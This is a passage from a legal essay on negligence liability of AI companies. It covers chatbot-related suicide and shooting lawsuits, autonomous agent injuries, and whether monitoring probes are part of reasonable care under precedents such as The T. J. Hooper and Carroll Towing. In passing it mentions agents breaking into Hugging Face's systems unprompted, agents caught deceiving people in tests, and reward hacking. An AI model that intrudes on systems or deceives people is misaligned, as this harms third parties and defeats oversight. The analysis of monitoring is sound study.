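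In his example, the company ran the chatbot itself, had already trained a suitable probe, and could have changed the replies after the third night without contacting anyone. If the chatbot's replies increased the risk, the general duty probably applies, and a jury would decide whether the company breached it by not monitoring.

The company's best precedent may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A young man killed himself after church pastors had counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not professional therapists had no duty to do so. A chatbot company could argue that it has even less of a relationship with its users than a pastor has with a member of his church. But *Nally* concerned a failure to prevent a suicide, and the argument is weaker if the chatbot actively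 worsened the user's condition.

In 2025, a federal court in Florida let such a claim go forward when it refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after using the company's chatbots. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

### When a user hurts someone else

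A person attacked by a user must also overcome the objection that the attacker chose to commit a crime. Courts once treated that choice as a near-complete defense, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend toward asking whether the company could have foreseen the misuse. AI companies have made this easier for plaintiffs to show by publicly warning that people could use their models for serious crimes. Yet some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, on the grounds that liability would be socially harmful or hard to administer. States disagree about whether to protect gun makers in this way and may well disagree about AI companies too.

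The more dangerous the thing a company controls, the easier it is to argue for a duty. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that someone who possesses anthrax must take care to stop others from stealing it and using it to kill. The same reasoning could apply to a model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, but not to a chatbot that repeats the opening hours of a public building.

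Litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is testing how far the duty extends. The shooting killed two people and wounded six others. In May 2026 the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two killed, sued OpenAI in federal court. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised the accused man on when and where he would find the most potential victims, and on which gun and ammunition to use. He has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

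The family's lawyers call OpenAI negligent for making a product that was unable or unwilling to push back harder, Orlando Weekly reported. They also argue in the complaint that ChatGPT needed guardrails to alert someone that the police might have to investigate, according to PBS. The criticism of ChatGPT's answers fits the general duty not to create a danger. The demand for an alert is much closer to *Tarasoff*, except that the patient in that case had threatened one identifiable woman and the victims here were people on a busy campus.

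OpenAI's motion to dismiss, which Law360 summarised, asserts that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The argument about knowledge could mean two things. If the messages would have looked harmless even to a careful reader, a probe might not have helped, and OpenAI's position is strong. If they revealed a plan that nobody at OpenAI noticed, the family can reply that the company didn't know because it didn't look. (In some other suits, plaintiffs allege that the company's own systems had already flagged the user, which makes ignorance harder to claim.)

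A judge might hesitate to accept either side's position in full. If ignorance were always a defence, a company could protect itself by switching off its monitors. But holding companies responsible for everything a monitor might have found would give them a strong reason to examine every private conversation. Some laws also expressly reject a general obligation to monitor users.

In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk". This helps the family if ChatGPT's advice made the attack more likely or more deadly. But a Florida appeal court declined to adopt the *Tarasoff* rule in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), although the legislature has since required therapists to report certain threats to the police. Based on these authorities, the family's complaint about the advice looks stronger than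 its complaint that OpenAI failed to raise an alarm.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026, and it could also decide the case on other grounds. OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects it, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the family's response.

Other cases over the shooting may produce a ruling on duty first. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). The state of Florida had already sued in June, accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). A federal judge later returned the state's case to a Florida court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims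 a duty of care.

### When an AI agent acts on its own

If an agent injures someone without any malicious instruction, the company can't blame a criminal user, but it can still argue that the injury was unforeseeable. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a heart patient who dies after a hospital agent wrongly moves them down the surgery list, and a resident who is burned after a household agent turns on a stove while they are asleep. The developer would describe each accident in detail and argue that nobody could have predicted that exact chain of events, while the plaintiff would argue that everyone knows autonomous agents sometimes make dangerous mistakes.

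Abungu wants judges to use the broader description when they decide whether a duty exists. He thinks they should accept, as a category, that an autonomous agent may physically injure people because it malfunctions, pursues the wrong goal or falls into the wrong hands. The details would still matter later, when a jury considers whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote from that carelessness. He limits the proposal to personal injury and to agents that work with little or no human oversight.

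He bases the proposal on what he calls developers' "abstraction choices". In his view, agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers choose performance over interpretable designs, so developers shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty. This seems only partly right. Nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable language model whose every step a person can follow, so developers often have no transparent alternative. But they still choose whether to release an agent, what to let it control and whether to monitor it. Those choices are enough to support a duty, even if the opacity is unavoidable.

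Ramakrishnan reaches a similar result from existing negligence law. A developer that says it could not predict or control its agent can be asked why it released the agent at all. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. The companies instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. (OpenAI's argument in the Florida case is different, because it concerns what a human user was planning.) Probes for deception and reward hacking make it even harder for a developer to plead unpredictability, since a company that builds a detector for a type of misconduct has plainly foreseen it.

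Foreseeability makes a duty easier to establish, but courts weigh it with other factors, and even a clear duty doesn't guarantee compensation. A developer that monitors its agent carefully but still fails to prevent an accident isn't negligent. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders.

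The type of harm can also defeat the claim, even when the absence of a malicious user seems to make the case for a duty easy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being sent there by a malicious user, but the victim of such an intrusion may suffer only financial loss. Ramakrishnan describes an agent that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, forcing the company to spend heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself. He thinks current tort law gives the company no remedy. If the agent had spread a destructive program to other machines, as in an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, the owners could sue for property damage under the general duty.

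To fill this gap, Ramakrishnan looks to the law on supervising employees. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let an outsider sue an investment bank over an employee's fraud, even though the loss was only financial. The court emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour that he might do this. Ramakrishnan argues that developers should owe a similar duty, especially since they make their agents rather than hire them. If a court agreed, a developer that had already caught an agent deceiving people in tests would be in much the same position as the bank.

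## When does a new safety device become part of reasonable care?

Once a judge accepts that an AI company owed the injured person reasonable care, a jury has to decide whether reasonable care required using a particular detector. Courts have faced similar questions about radios, X-rays, eye tests and hospital monitors, usually when only some people had adopted them. The decision American lawyers cite most often is about radios on two tugboats.

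### The tugs without working radios

On 7 March 1928, the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads in Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. The weather was fair, and around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only harbour of refuge on that part of the coast. By the time the wind rose to a gale off New Jersey the next morning, it was too late to turn back. The last barge in each tow sank on 10 March, but both barges' crews survived.

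Four other tugs, each also towing three loaded barges, had left the Virginia Capes the same afternoon, and all four took shelter behind the breakwater on 8 March. Three of their captains testified that they had heard radio weather reports. The government broadcast forecasts twice a day from a naval station at Arlington, and that morning's forecast predicted increasing winds from the east and southeast. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard no forecast. The *Hooper*'s captain owned a radio that was practically useless before the voyage began, and the *Montrose*'s captain had a home-made set in poor working order.

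The owners of the lost coal sued, and the owner of the barges also claimed against the tugs. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, did not blame the two captains for misreading the sky or the barometer. He found that the three captains who heard the radio reports would not have stopped without them, so the negligence claim depended on whether the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* should have had working radios. No statute required radios on these tugs, since the federal radio law covered only steamers carrying fifty or more people. Coxe still held that the tugs' owner had to supply effective sets. One captain had estimated that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios, and Coxe called the practice almost universal, although many of the sets belonged to the captains.

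Causation was unusually easy to prove. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that if he had heard the reports he "certainly would have gone into" the breakwater, and the captain of the *Hooper* said he would "quite likely" have done the same. A plaintiff suing an AI company will rarely have such admissions, or three competitors who can testify that they reached safety because they used the device. Coxe also found both barges unfit for sea, one because it leaked and the other mainly because it was overloaded, so he divided the loss between the owners of the tugs and the owners of the barges.

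The tugs' owner appealed. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand upheld the result for a federal appeals court but described the evidence differently. Whitney's economics course outline, *The T.J. Hooper*, reprints most of Hand's discussion of the radios. Hand thought it unfair to say that tug companies had a general custom of supplying them, because only one company did. The others relied on their crews, whose sets were "partly a toy". But a suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

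### Lagging industries and slack competitors

Hand gave two reasons for holding the owner liable. First, a court doesn't have to accept an industry's habits as careful, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He thought some precautions were "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". His second reason was narrower: only some tugs had radios, so the court could say that those who had them were right and the others were "too slack".

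Uneven adoption was enough to decide the case, because some tug crews did use radios. Lawyers far more often quote the passage about whole industries that lag in adopting new devices. In AI cases, the two arguments help different plaintiffs.

Uneven adoption of monitoring could help a plaintiff injured by a cyberattack that a model assisted. Google already runs probes for cyber misuse in Gemini, so the plaintiff could argue that a developer with no comparable monitoring was too lax. The student can't name a company that runs a probe for suicidal intent, so he would have to persuade a jury of the much broader claim that the whole industry has lagged.

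He might describe the device more broadly, as activation probes in general. Coxe's opinion gives him some support, because Coxe observed that people were using radio in almost every field, not just on tugs. But a probe trained on cyberattacks can't detect despair, so it can't simply be put to another use the way a kitchen radio can be used on a boat.

Like the owner of the *Montrose*, the company in the student's case already had a device but had not put it in working order. The tug owner could not escape liability by pointing out that the broken sets belonged to the captains. An AI company would probably also fail if it argued that its probe was only a research project, provided that finishing it was easy. If the probe still needed months of testing, the comparison with a broken radio would be much weaker.

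Uneven adoption doesn't prove that a device is worth having, since the first companies to buy it may have made a mistake. Hand therefore also considered what the radios cost and how well they worked. A plaintiff should do the same with probes. Google's experience shows that a probe can run in a consumer product, but not that every developer could build a good one.

Writers on AI sometimes treat *Hooper* as a case against an entire industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) say in *Catastrophic Liability* that going without a working radio was common practice, and use the case to argue that voluntary AI safety standards already carry weight in negligence claims. Their point about standards is reasonable, but Coxe's findings contradict their account of the facts. Coxe and Hand disagreed less than it seems, because Coxe counted the radios on board, whoever owned them, while Hand counted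 the companies that supplied them.

The legal scholar Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, criticised the decision on grounds of both history and principle. He argued that Hand had misunderstood the role of custom in the case. He thought custom should normally settle what counts as reasonable care when the parties have a contract, as tug owners and their customers do, but not when the injured person is a stranger. Customers can bargain for the precautions they are willing to pay for, so the practices that survive are probably sensible.

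On that view, AI companies' usual practice would count more against the student, who agreed to use the service, than against the family of someone a user shot. But that view depends on customers knowing what they are getting. The student could not see whether a probe was running, let alone bargain for one, so the industry's practice is poor evidence of what he and other users would have wanted.

### X-rays and the eye-pressure test

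Doctors have faced the same problem with devices that let them look inside the body. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) draws on the historian Tal Golan's account of X-rays, which Röntgen first demonstrated in 1895. Many doctors considered X-rays an interesting toy and worried that jurors would give too much weight to pictures they could not properly assess. Judges still began admitting the pictures as evidence in 1897. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly to protect themselves. X-rays became routine partly because they were useful in lawsuits.

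The use of probes could spread in the same way. The student's lawyers can use the replayed score as evidence whether or not the company was legally required to run the probe in its live service. A developer that expects plaintiffs to replay conversations may well check the scores first.

Doctors did not have to use X-rays every time, though. In *Derr v. Bonney* (1951), a doctor put a patient's ankle in a cast and did not X-ray it afterwards. The Washington Supreme Court cleared him because he had not departed from what other doctors ordinarily did (Peizer, 1975, *Physicians and Surgeons*).

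The same court abandoned this deference in a case about glaucoma, a disease that slowly destroys the optic nerve. Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 and returned repeatedly from 1963 with trouble they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found she had glaucoma. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. The doctor thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

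In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held that eye doctors were negligent as a matter of law for not giving a patient under 40 a pressure test for glaucoma. Experts on both sides had agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients that young, and the jury had found for the doctors. About one in 25,000 people under 40 had glaucoma, compared with 2% to 3% of older people. Justice Hunter, who wrote the court's opinion, described the test as simple, relatively inexpensive and harmless, and said it would undoubtedly detect the disease. He also quoted Hand on industries that lag in adopting new devices. Three justices agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had followed the standards of their profession. They preferred something closer to strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

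The court had too much confidence in the test. Peizer reports objections from eye specialists that high pressure doesn't always mean glaucoma, that low pressure doesn't rule it out, and that the instrument can scratch the cornea. Kelly and Manguno-Mire (2008), in *Helling v. Carey, Caveat Medicus*, add that the test produces many false positives in people under 40. The rarity of the disease makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the test wrongly flagged 5% of healthy young patients. For each patient with glaucoma, doctors would have to investigate about 1,250 healthy people:

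25,000 × 0.05 = 1,250

The same arithmetic applies to any probe for something rare, although suicidal intent is surely more common among chatbot users than glaucoma is among young people.

Peizer also feared that *Helling* would have no natural limit. Blood counts, urine tests and electrocardiograms are cheap and safe too, so doctors might have to give them to everyone. An AI company could make a similar objection. If it ran twenty probes, each for a different danger and each wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations, and their errors were independent, the share of harmless conversations that triggered at least one alarm would be:

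1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A jury hears about only one injury and one missing probe, so it might easily overlook the burden of running all twenty.

The state's legislature tried to reverse *Helling* in 1975. The original bill would have judged doctors by the skill and care that other members of their profession "practiced", but the final version said "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen*, a later glaucoma case, Justice Horowitz (1979) relied on that change to conclude that the *Helling* rule still applied. He reasoned that eye doctors possessed the skill to perform extra tests even if they did not ordinarily perform them. Two dissenting justices thought this reading defeated the obvious purpose of the law, and they quoted a committee report that named *Helling* as the reason for the bill.

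The patient, Elisabeth Gates, was 54 and so short-sighted that her risk of glaucoma was double the normal level. Her first eye pressure readings were borderline. Her doctor could have dilated her pupils to see the optic nerve better, or tested her field of vision, but he did neither. She returned to the clinic twelve times over the next two years as her sight got worse, and she eventually became functionally blind.

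*Gates* is a better guide than *Helling* for a case about probes. The court in *Gates* ordered a new trial rather than declaring the doctors negligent. It said the trial judge should have instructed the jury to consider the extra tests' cost, ease of use, risk to the patient and reliability. Horowitz also wrote that doctors needed to use the extra tests only when other tests were inconclusive or something abnormal had caused concern. Developers that use a probe as a first filter already work in roughly this way.

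Kelly and Manguno-Mire write that other states have not followed *Helling*, but the decision seems to have changed eye care far beyond Washington. In *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists*, Ruskiewicz, Godio and colleagues (1983) studied an optometry college in Pennsylvania and an eye centre in Maryland and found an increase in pressure tests on patients under 40. Other publications suggested that optometrists in private practice had made the same change nationwide. The researchers saw no strong sign of better care and warned that costs might rise. Kelly and Manguno-Mire say that the change has raised costs without a matching improvement in health.

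*Top triggers for malpractice suits*, an article in the trade magazine Optometric Management, lists *Helling* as one of two court cases that changed standards in eye care more than the professions' own rules did. A verdict against one AI company might similarly lead its competitors to install probes, even in states where the verdict has no legal force, though the probes wouldn't necessarily make users safer.

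### Hospital monitors and ear protection

A case from the District of Columbia is closer to AI companies' position today, because only some hospitals had the device at issue. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), a healthy 36-year-old woman suffered severe brain damage during elective surgery in November 1987. Her lawyers argued that a nurse had put her breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe. They said a monitor that measured the carbon dioxide she breathed out would have revealed the mistake, but the hospital had not provided one.

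Some teaching hospitals were already using these monitors, and professional guidelines encouraged their use without requiring it. The hospital's head of anaesthesiology had asked for them months earlier, warning that the hospital would otherwise fall below the national standard of care. A jury found the hospital negligent, and the District's highest court upheld the verdict. The court held only that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that a reasonably careful hospital of this kind would have had a monitor by then, not that every hospital needed one.

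Kelly and Manguno-Mire note that the court considered two conflicting sets of guidelines and thought both could help the jury. They also cite Patricia Recupero, who has written about medical guidelines in court. She thinks that after this case, an expert may testify that a careful practitioner would follow the latest innovations even before everyone has adopted them. Kelly and Manguno-Mire are uneasy about giving experts so much freedom. In a case about cyber misuse, it would let an expert tell the jury which developers run probes and compare the defendant with companies of similar size. A small business that hosts an open model could reply that it isn't comparable to a leading developer.

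The English High Court took another approach to slow adoption in *Thompson v. Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984). Men who had worked in noisy shipyards for decades had lost much of their hearing. The industry had long known that noise caused deafness, but employers generally did little about it. Mr Justice Mustill held the employers negligent only from 1963, when the government published guidance on noise at work. After that, he found, they had no excuse for failing to supply ear protection. The men could recover compensation only for the damage caused by the employers' negligence from that date.

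This approach would suit a technology developing as quickly as probes. A court could excuse a developer for having no probes in 2024 and find it negligent for still having none a few years later. But the men in *Thompson* lost their hearing gradually, so the judge could separate the loss before 1963 from the loss after it. The student was injured on a single night, so his whole claim would depend on whether that night fell before or after the date the court chose.

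### Should custom protect AI developers?

Courts usually judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, which is why *Helling* was controversial. Peizer explains that judges and jurors lack the knowledge to choose between medical treatments, and that a bad outcome may prejudice them against the doctor. Courts also seem to have assumed that doctors' customs come from concern for their patients, while business customs often come from a desire for profit.

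Even doctors can't always rely on custom. A jury may find an accepted practice careless if other doctors testify that it is inadequate, or if the mistake is obvious to anyone, as when a surgeon trusts a nurse's count and leaves a sponge inside a patient.

Choi considers whether AI developers should have the same protection. Professionals often disagree about the best method, and a doctor who follows a recognised minority approach isn't negligent just because most doctors reject it. Choi thinks a similar rule may suit AI, because its methods are changing quickly and companies use them in very different settings. Under that rule, experts would have to explain in court what developers do, and a company would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

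Under a professional rule, evidence of uneven adoption, which helped defeat the tug owner, could protect an AI company. The ordinary rule lets a plaintiff point to companies that use probes and argue that the defendant was too lax. Under a professional rule, the defendant could respond that some respected developers rely on probes and others on text monitors, and that it reasonably followed the second group.

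The case for treating developers as professionals is fairly weak at present. Hurwitz and Lu point out that the professional standard mostly applies to fields that regulate their own members, and AI developers need no licence. Choi doesn't consider a licence essential, but he expects that developers treated as professionals would need a kind of malpractice insurance that did not exist when he wrote in 2024. Deciding whether to monitor a chatbot is also a business decision, much like a tug owner's decision about radios.

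But Hurwitz and Lu also see a difficulty with the ordinary standard. They compare AI developers with the sales representatives who advise surgeons on using a medical device during an operation. The representatives have no medical licence but may understand the device better than the surgeon. It would be odd to leave such technical judgments entirely to a jury just because the expert has no licence.

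Choi writes that, under the ordinary standard of care, a developer can't excuse itself by claiming ignorance of a commonly used technique or by following an industry that takes too few precautions. But he doesn't think a reasonable developer must adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. A probe for cyber misuse is arguably no longer cutting-edge research, but a probe for suicidal intent probably still is, since the published tests are small and their results vary.

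Written standards can also show what careful companies do. Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, and collected 107 cases in which courts discussed industry standards. They reviewed and summarised the cases, then had ChatGPT look for further patterns and write a first draft of the survey, which they revised. As one check, they told ChatGPT that the draft contained a false citation and asked it to find an example. The published footnotes still give two different volume numbers for one opinion, so a lawyer should look up any case before relying on it. The sample includes only reported decisions, and Hurwitz and Lu do not treat it as comprehensive.

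Their main finding is that a standard rarely decides a case. Unless a statute gives the standard special force, a company can lose despite complying with it or win despite ignoring it. Many disputes are about whether the jury should hear about the standard, and for what purpose. A Mississippi court refused to accept a 1975 engineering standard as proof of what the industry had known in 1974. In another case, a federal appeals court let the plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible.

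If a standards body recommended activation probes next year, the student could probably use the recommendation to help show that a probe had been feasible. He would have more trouble using it to prove that the company should have known at the time that it needed one. A company that followed a current standard that doesn't mention probes would have useful evidence of care, but not a complete defence.

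Hurwitz and Lu also argue that custom deserves respect mainly because it reflects what an industry has learned over many years. AI companies have had little time to learn, so their practice is weak evidence of what reasonable care requires, whether a defendant points out that most of them don't use probes or a plaintiff points to two or three recent adopters.

### What persuaded the courts

Courts were most willing to require a device when it was cheap and seemed reliable. The radio, the pressure test and the ear protection all cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a probe because it is cheap to run, although building it and responding to its alarms can be expensive. It is harder to predict whether a court would find a probe reliable, because judges may misunderstand a test, as they did in *Helling*. A plaintiff who proposes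 a particular probe should also expect the defendant to cross-examine his expert about its false alarms.

Courts seem to have given more weight to partial adoption than to the severity of the injury. Tug owners were liable for lost coal and barges, a relatively minor kind of harm, after other tugs had used their radios and stayed safe. *Helling* shows that a court may impose liability even when no one has adopted the precaution, if the harm is blindness and the precaution is simple, but other states did not follow it. A plaintiff harmed by a cyberattack can therefore make a stronger argument about custom than the student can, even if the loss is less serious. The student can point to a permanent disability and a cheap device, but evidence that another chatbot company had switched on a probe for suicidal intent before his fourth night would help him much more.

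## Would monitoring have been worth its cost, and would it have prevented the harm?

To decide what a careful company would have done, a jury has to weigh the precaution against the danger. American lawyers often describe that weighing with a formula that Judge Hand set out in another case about boats, fifteen years after *The T. J. Hooper*.

### The barge without a watchman

On 4 January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, shortly after a tug's deckhand and a harbour master had carelessly adjusted their mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. The barge tipped over, dumped its cargo of flour and sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board the barge to notice the leak. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had left twenty-one hours before the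 barges broke loose.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame because the bargee was away. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that a barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if:

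B < P × L

For example, a careful person buys a $300 lock if it would remove a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, because the expected loss is $500. The same person may do without the lock if it costs $600.

Hand did not put any numbers into the formula. He observed that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and held only that the *Anna C* should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. He reasoned that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so he left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

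Both sides of the formula are marginal, meaning they measure the difference made by adding one more precaution to those already in place. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), illustrates this with *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata* (1988). A company lost money to forged cheques and blamed its bank, which examined the signatures on only a small random sample. Examining every cheque would have cost the bank about $125,000 more a year and would have stopped few additional forgeries, if any. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank.

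An AI company can make the same argument about a probe. The relevant figure for the formula is how many more dangerous conversations the probe would catch than the existing safeguards do, not the total harm that chatbots do to suicidal users or the share of dangerous conversations that the probe would catch if it were the only safeguard. The company in the student's case had only a phrase screen, so a probe might have caught many more.

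### Do judges and juries use the formula?

The formula is far more prominent in law schools than in courtrooms. *The Carroll Towing Company Case and the Teaching of Tort Law* (Kelley, 2001) found that every American torts casebook then in print featured it prominently, but that only two reprinted enough of the opinion to show how Hand applied it. Before stating the formula, Hand reviewed thirteen earlier cases about unattended vessels. By Kelley's count, the courts had found negligence in seven and no liability in six. Hand used the formula to try to explain why no general rule fitted them all.

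Appeal judges and the *Restatement* do use similar reasoning. The *Restatement (Third)* lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. But Gilles (2001) points out in *On Determining Negligence* that the instructions judges give juries differ greatly from these statements. A typical instruction mentions a reasonable person without explaining the term. Under California's standard instruction, for instance, jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and the instruction doesn't mention costs.

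Lawyers can also rarely supply the numbers the formula needs. Hand himself admitted in 1949 that courts often couldn't estimate any of its three quantities. Weil (2023), in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, says many judges and lawyers still treat a loose approximation of the formula as the ideal, but he disagrees with them.

Jaeger tested how ordinary people judge these cases. In five experiments, 1,046 participants read short accounts of accidents that gave the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm without it and the size of the loss. They then rated whether the defendant had been negligent. In one account, a farmer chose a cheaper farming method that might cause a landslide and destroy a neighbour's barn. Some participants read that the safer method would have cost $100,000 more and would have eliminated a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn. The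 expected loss was only $800, but 44% of these participants considered the farmer negligent.

The probability of harm affected the ratings in all five experiments, beyond its role in the formula. Cost affected them in four, and the size of the loss in only one. The experiment where cost had no apparent effect was the only one in which the defendant was a company, a cricket club that had not put up a safety net. Participants gave about the same ratings whether the net cost $4 or $14,400. Jaeger acknowledges that this could be chance, but earlier research also suggests that people hold companies to a higher standard than individuals. People who read a short story may also judge differently than they would after sitting through a trial.

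An AI company should therefore not expect its monitoring budget to impress a jury. It would do better to argue that the danger was improbable. The company would probably say that perhaps one conversation in a million is dangerous, while the student would say that the probability was much higher for him after three nights of messages about being a burden and giving away his things.

Older American courts do not seem to have given much weight to cost either. Jaeger cites a study by Gary Schwartz of nineteenth-century tort opinions from New Hampshire and California, which found no case in which expense alone excused a defendant who had left out a safety precaution. In England, the House of Lords cleared a cricket club in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) after a ball flew about a hundred yards and hit a woman on a quiet road, because the chance of such an accident was so small. Lord Reid thought it would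 be wrong to take into account how difficult precautions were. *Wagon Mound No. 2* (1967) later allowed courts to find a defendant careless for failing to avoid a small but real risk that was easy to avoid. Failing to use a cheap probe could fall within that exception.

### A worked example

A company can use the formula to decide whether to switch on a probe, and an expert can use it to defend or criticise that decision, even if jurors never see it. The following example is invented. A chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous because the user is at serious risk of suicide. A probe flags 90% of the dangerous conversations and 0.1% of the others. These rates are generous, since none of the high-stakes probes that McKenzie and colleagues tested did nearly as well. A language model then rereads every flagged conversation. It keeps 95% of the true alarms and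 1% of the false ones, and people review those.

| Stage | Dangerous conversations per day | Harmless conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| After the probe | 90 | about 100,000 |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 1,000 |

The probe wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but just one in about 1,100 of its alarms is real because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. The glaucoma test in *Helling* had the same base-rate problem. After the second check, about one alarm in thirteen is real, which is low but manageable for human reviewers.

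If each review costs $20, the reviewers cost about $7.9 million a year:

1,085.5 × $20 × 365 ≈ $7.9 million

To estimate the benefit, suppose that one dangerous conversation in 1,000 ends in death, that an intervention prevents the death 20% of the time, and that a life is worth $13 million, which is close to the value American regulators use when they assess safety rules. Then:

85.5 × 365 × 0.001 × 0.2 × $13 million ≈ $81 million

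The system would save about six lives a year, a benefit worth roughly ten times the cost of the reviews. Building and running the probe would add to that cost, but hardly enough to outweigh the benefit. On these figures, a company with no other safeguard would fail Hand's test if it left the probe off. The benefit would cover the cost of the reviews even if they prevented only one death every twenty months or so.

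Now suppose that the company already runs a text monitor, which catches most of the same conversations, so that the probe and second check add only 8 of the 100. The benefit of adding them is much smaller:

8 × 365 × 0.001 × 0.2 × $13 million ≈ $7.6 million

This is less than the $7.9 million cost, so the formula no longer requires the probe. The result is close, though. A plaintiff's expert would object that some of the $7.9 million pays for reviewing true alarms that the text monitor would have raised anyway. Excluding those reviews lowers the cost to about $7.4 million. But the language model also has to reread about 100,000 conversations a day. If each costs one cent to reread, the total rises to about $7.7 million, which is again slightly more than the probe's expected benefit.

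That margin is too narrow to support much of a conclusion. The difference between $81 million and $7.6 million is more informative because it comes entirely from what the company was already doing. Proving that a probe has high recall therefore isn't enough to show that a company with other monitors was careless. The plaintiff also needs to know which dangerous conversations those monitors miss.

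The example also understates the benefit because it counts only deaths, leaving out people like the student who survive with serious injuries. On the other hand, if only one dangerous conversation in 10,000 ends in death, the $81 million falls to about $8 million. The company can measure how often its probe raises an alarm, but it often won't learn what happened to the user afterwards. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes that companies using AI report serious failures and near misses to a central database, partly to give courts better data for estimating the probability of harm.

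For weapons and large cyberattacks, the size of the potential loss can matter more than the base rate. Ramakrishnan gives an illustration in which a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. A $50 million safety programme reduces the risk of it to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme reduces the risk to 0.1%. The better programme costs $150 million more, but it lowers the expected loss by $800 million:

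(0.005 − 0.001) × $200 billion = $800 million

Hand's formula would therefore require it. This may help explain why developers have been more willing to pay for probes against weapons and cyberattacks than for probes against suicidal intent, though they may also care more about dangers that could ruin the company. The developer in Ramakrishnan's illustration has assets of only $5 billion, so it could not pay for all the harm the catastrophe would cause. He argues that negligence law still gives such a company a reason to buy the better programme, because a careful company may escape liability altogether.

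### The costs to users

The example so far includes only the company's spending, but monitoring would also reduce users' privacy. In a year, reviewers would read about 365,000 harmless conversations, many of them probably about grief, illness or despair. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and some would stop if they knew a stranger might read what they wrote. The loss of privacy comes mainly from keeping the conversations and showing some to reviewers, since the probe itself reveals nothing to anyone.

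The loss of privacy is hard to price, but the example shows how large it would have to be to outweigh the probe's benefit. Without a text monitor, that benefit exceeds the cost of review by about $73 million a year, or about $200 for each harmless conversation that someone reads. The probe is therefore still worth having if users would, on average, accept less than $200 for the intrusion. If a good text monitor is already in place, the probe provides no surplus to offset the loss of privacy.

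A company could avoid human review by having the probe trigger interruptions automatically, but this would interrupt about 100,000 harmless conversations a day. How much that matters depends on the kind of interruption. A short message with the number of a crisis line takes most people a few seconds to read. A refusal to continue could keep a nurse from getting an answer to an urgent question about an overdose, or leave a grieving person feeling rejected.

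Calling the police is the most drastic response. If reviewers did so for only one false alarm in a hundred, they would send officers on about 3,650 needless visits a year to help prevent about six deaths. Such visits can humiliate people in front of their families and occasionally turn violent. A plaintiff should therefore choose carefully which response he says the company owed him.

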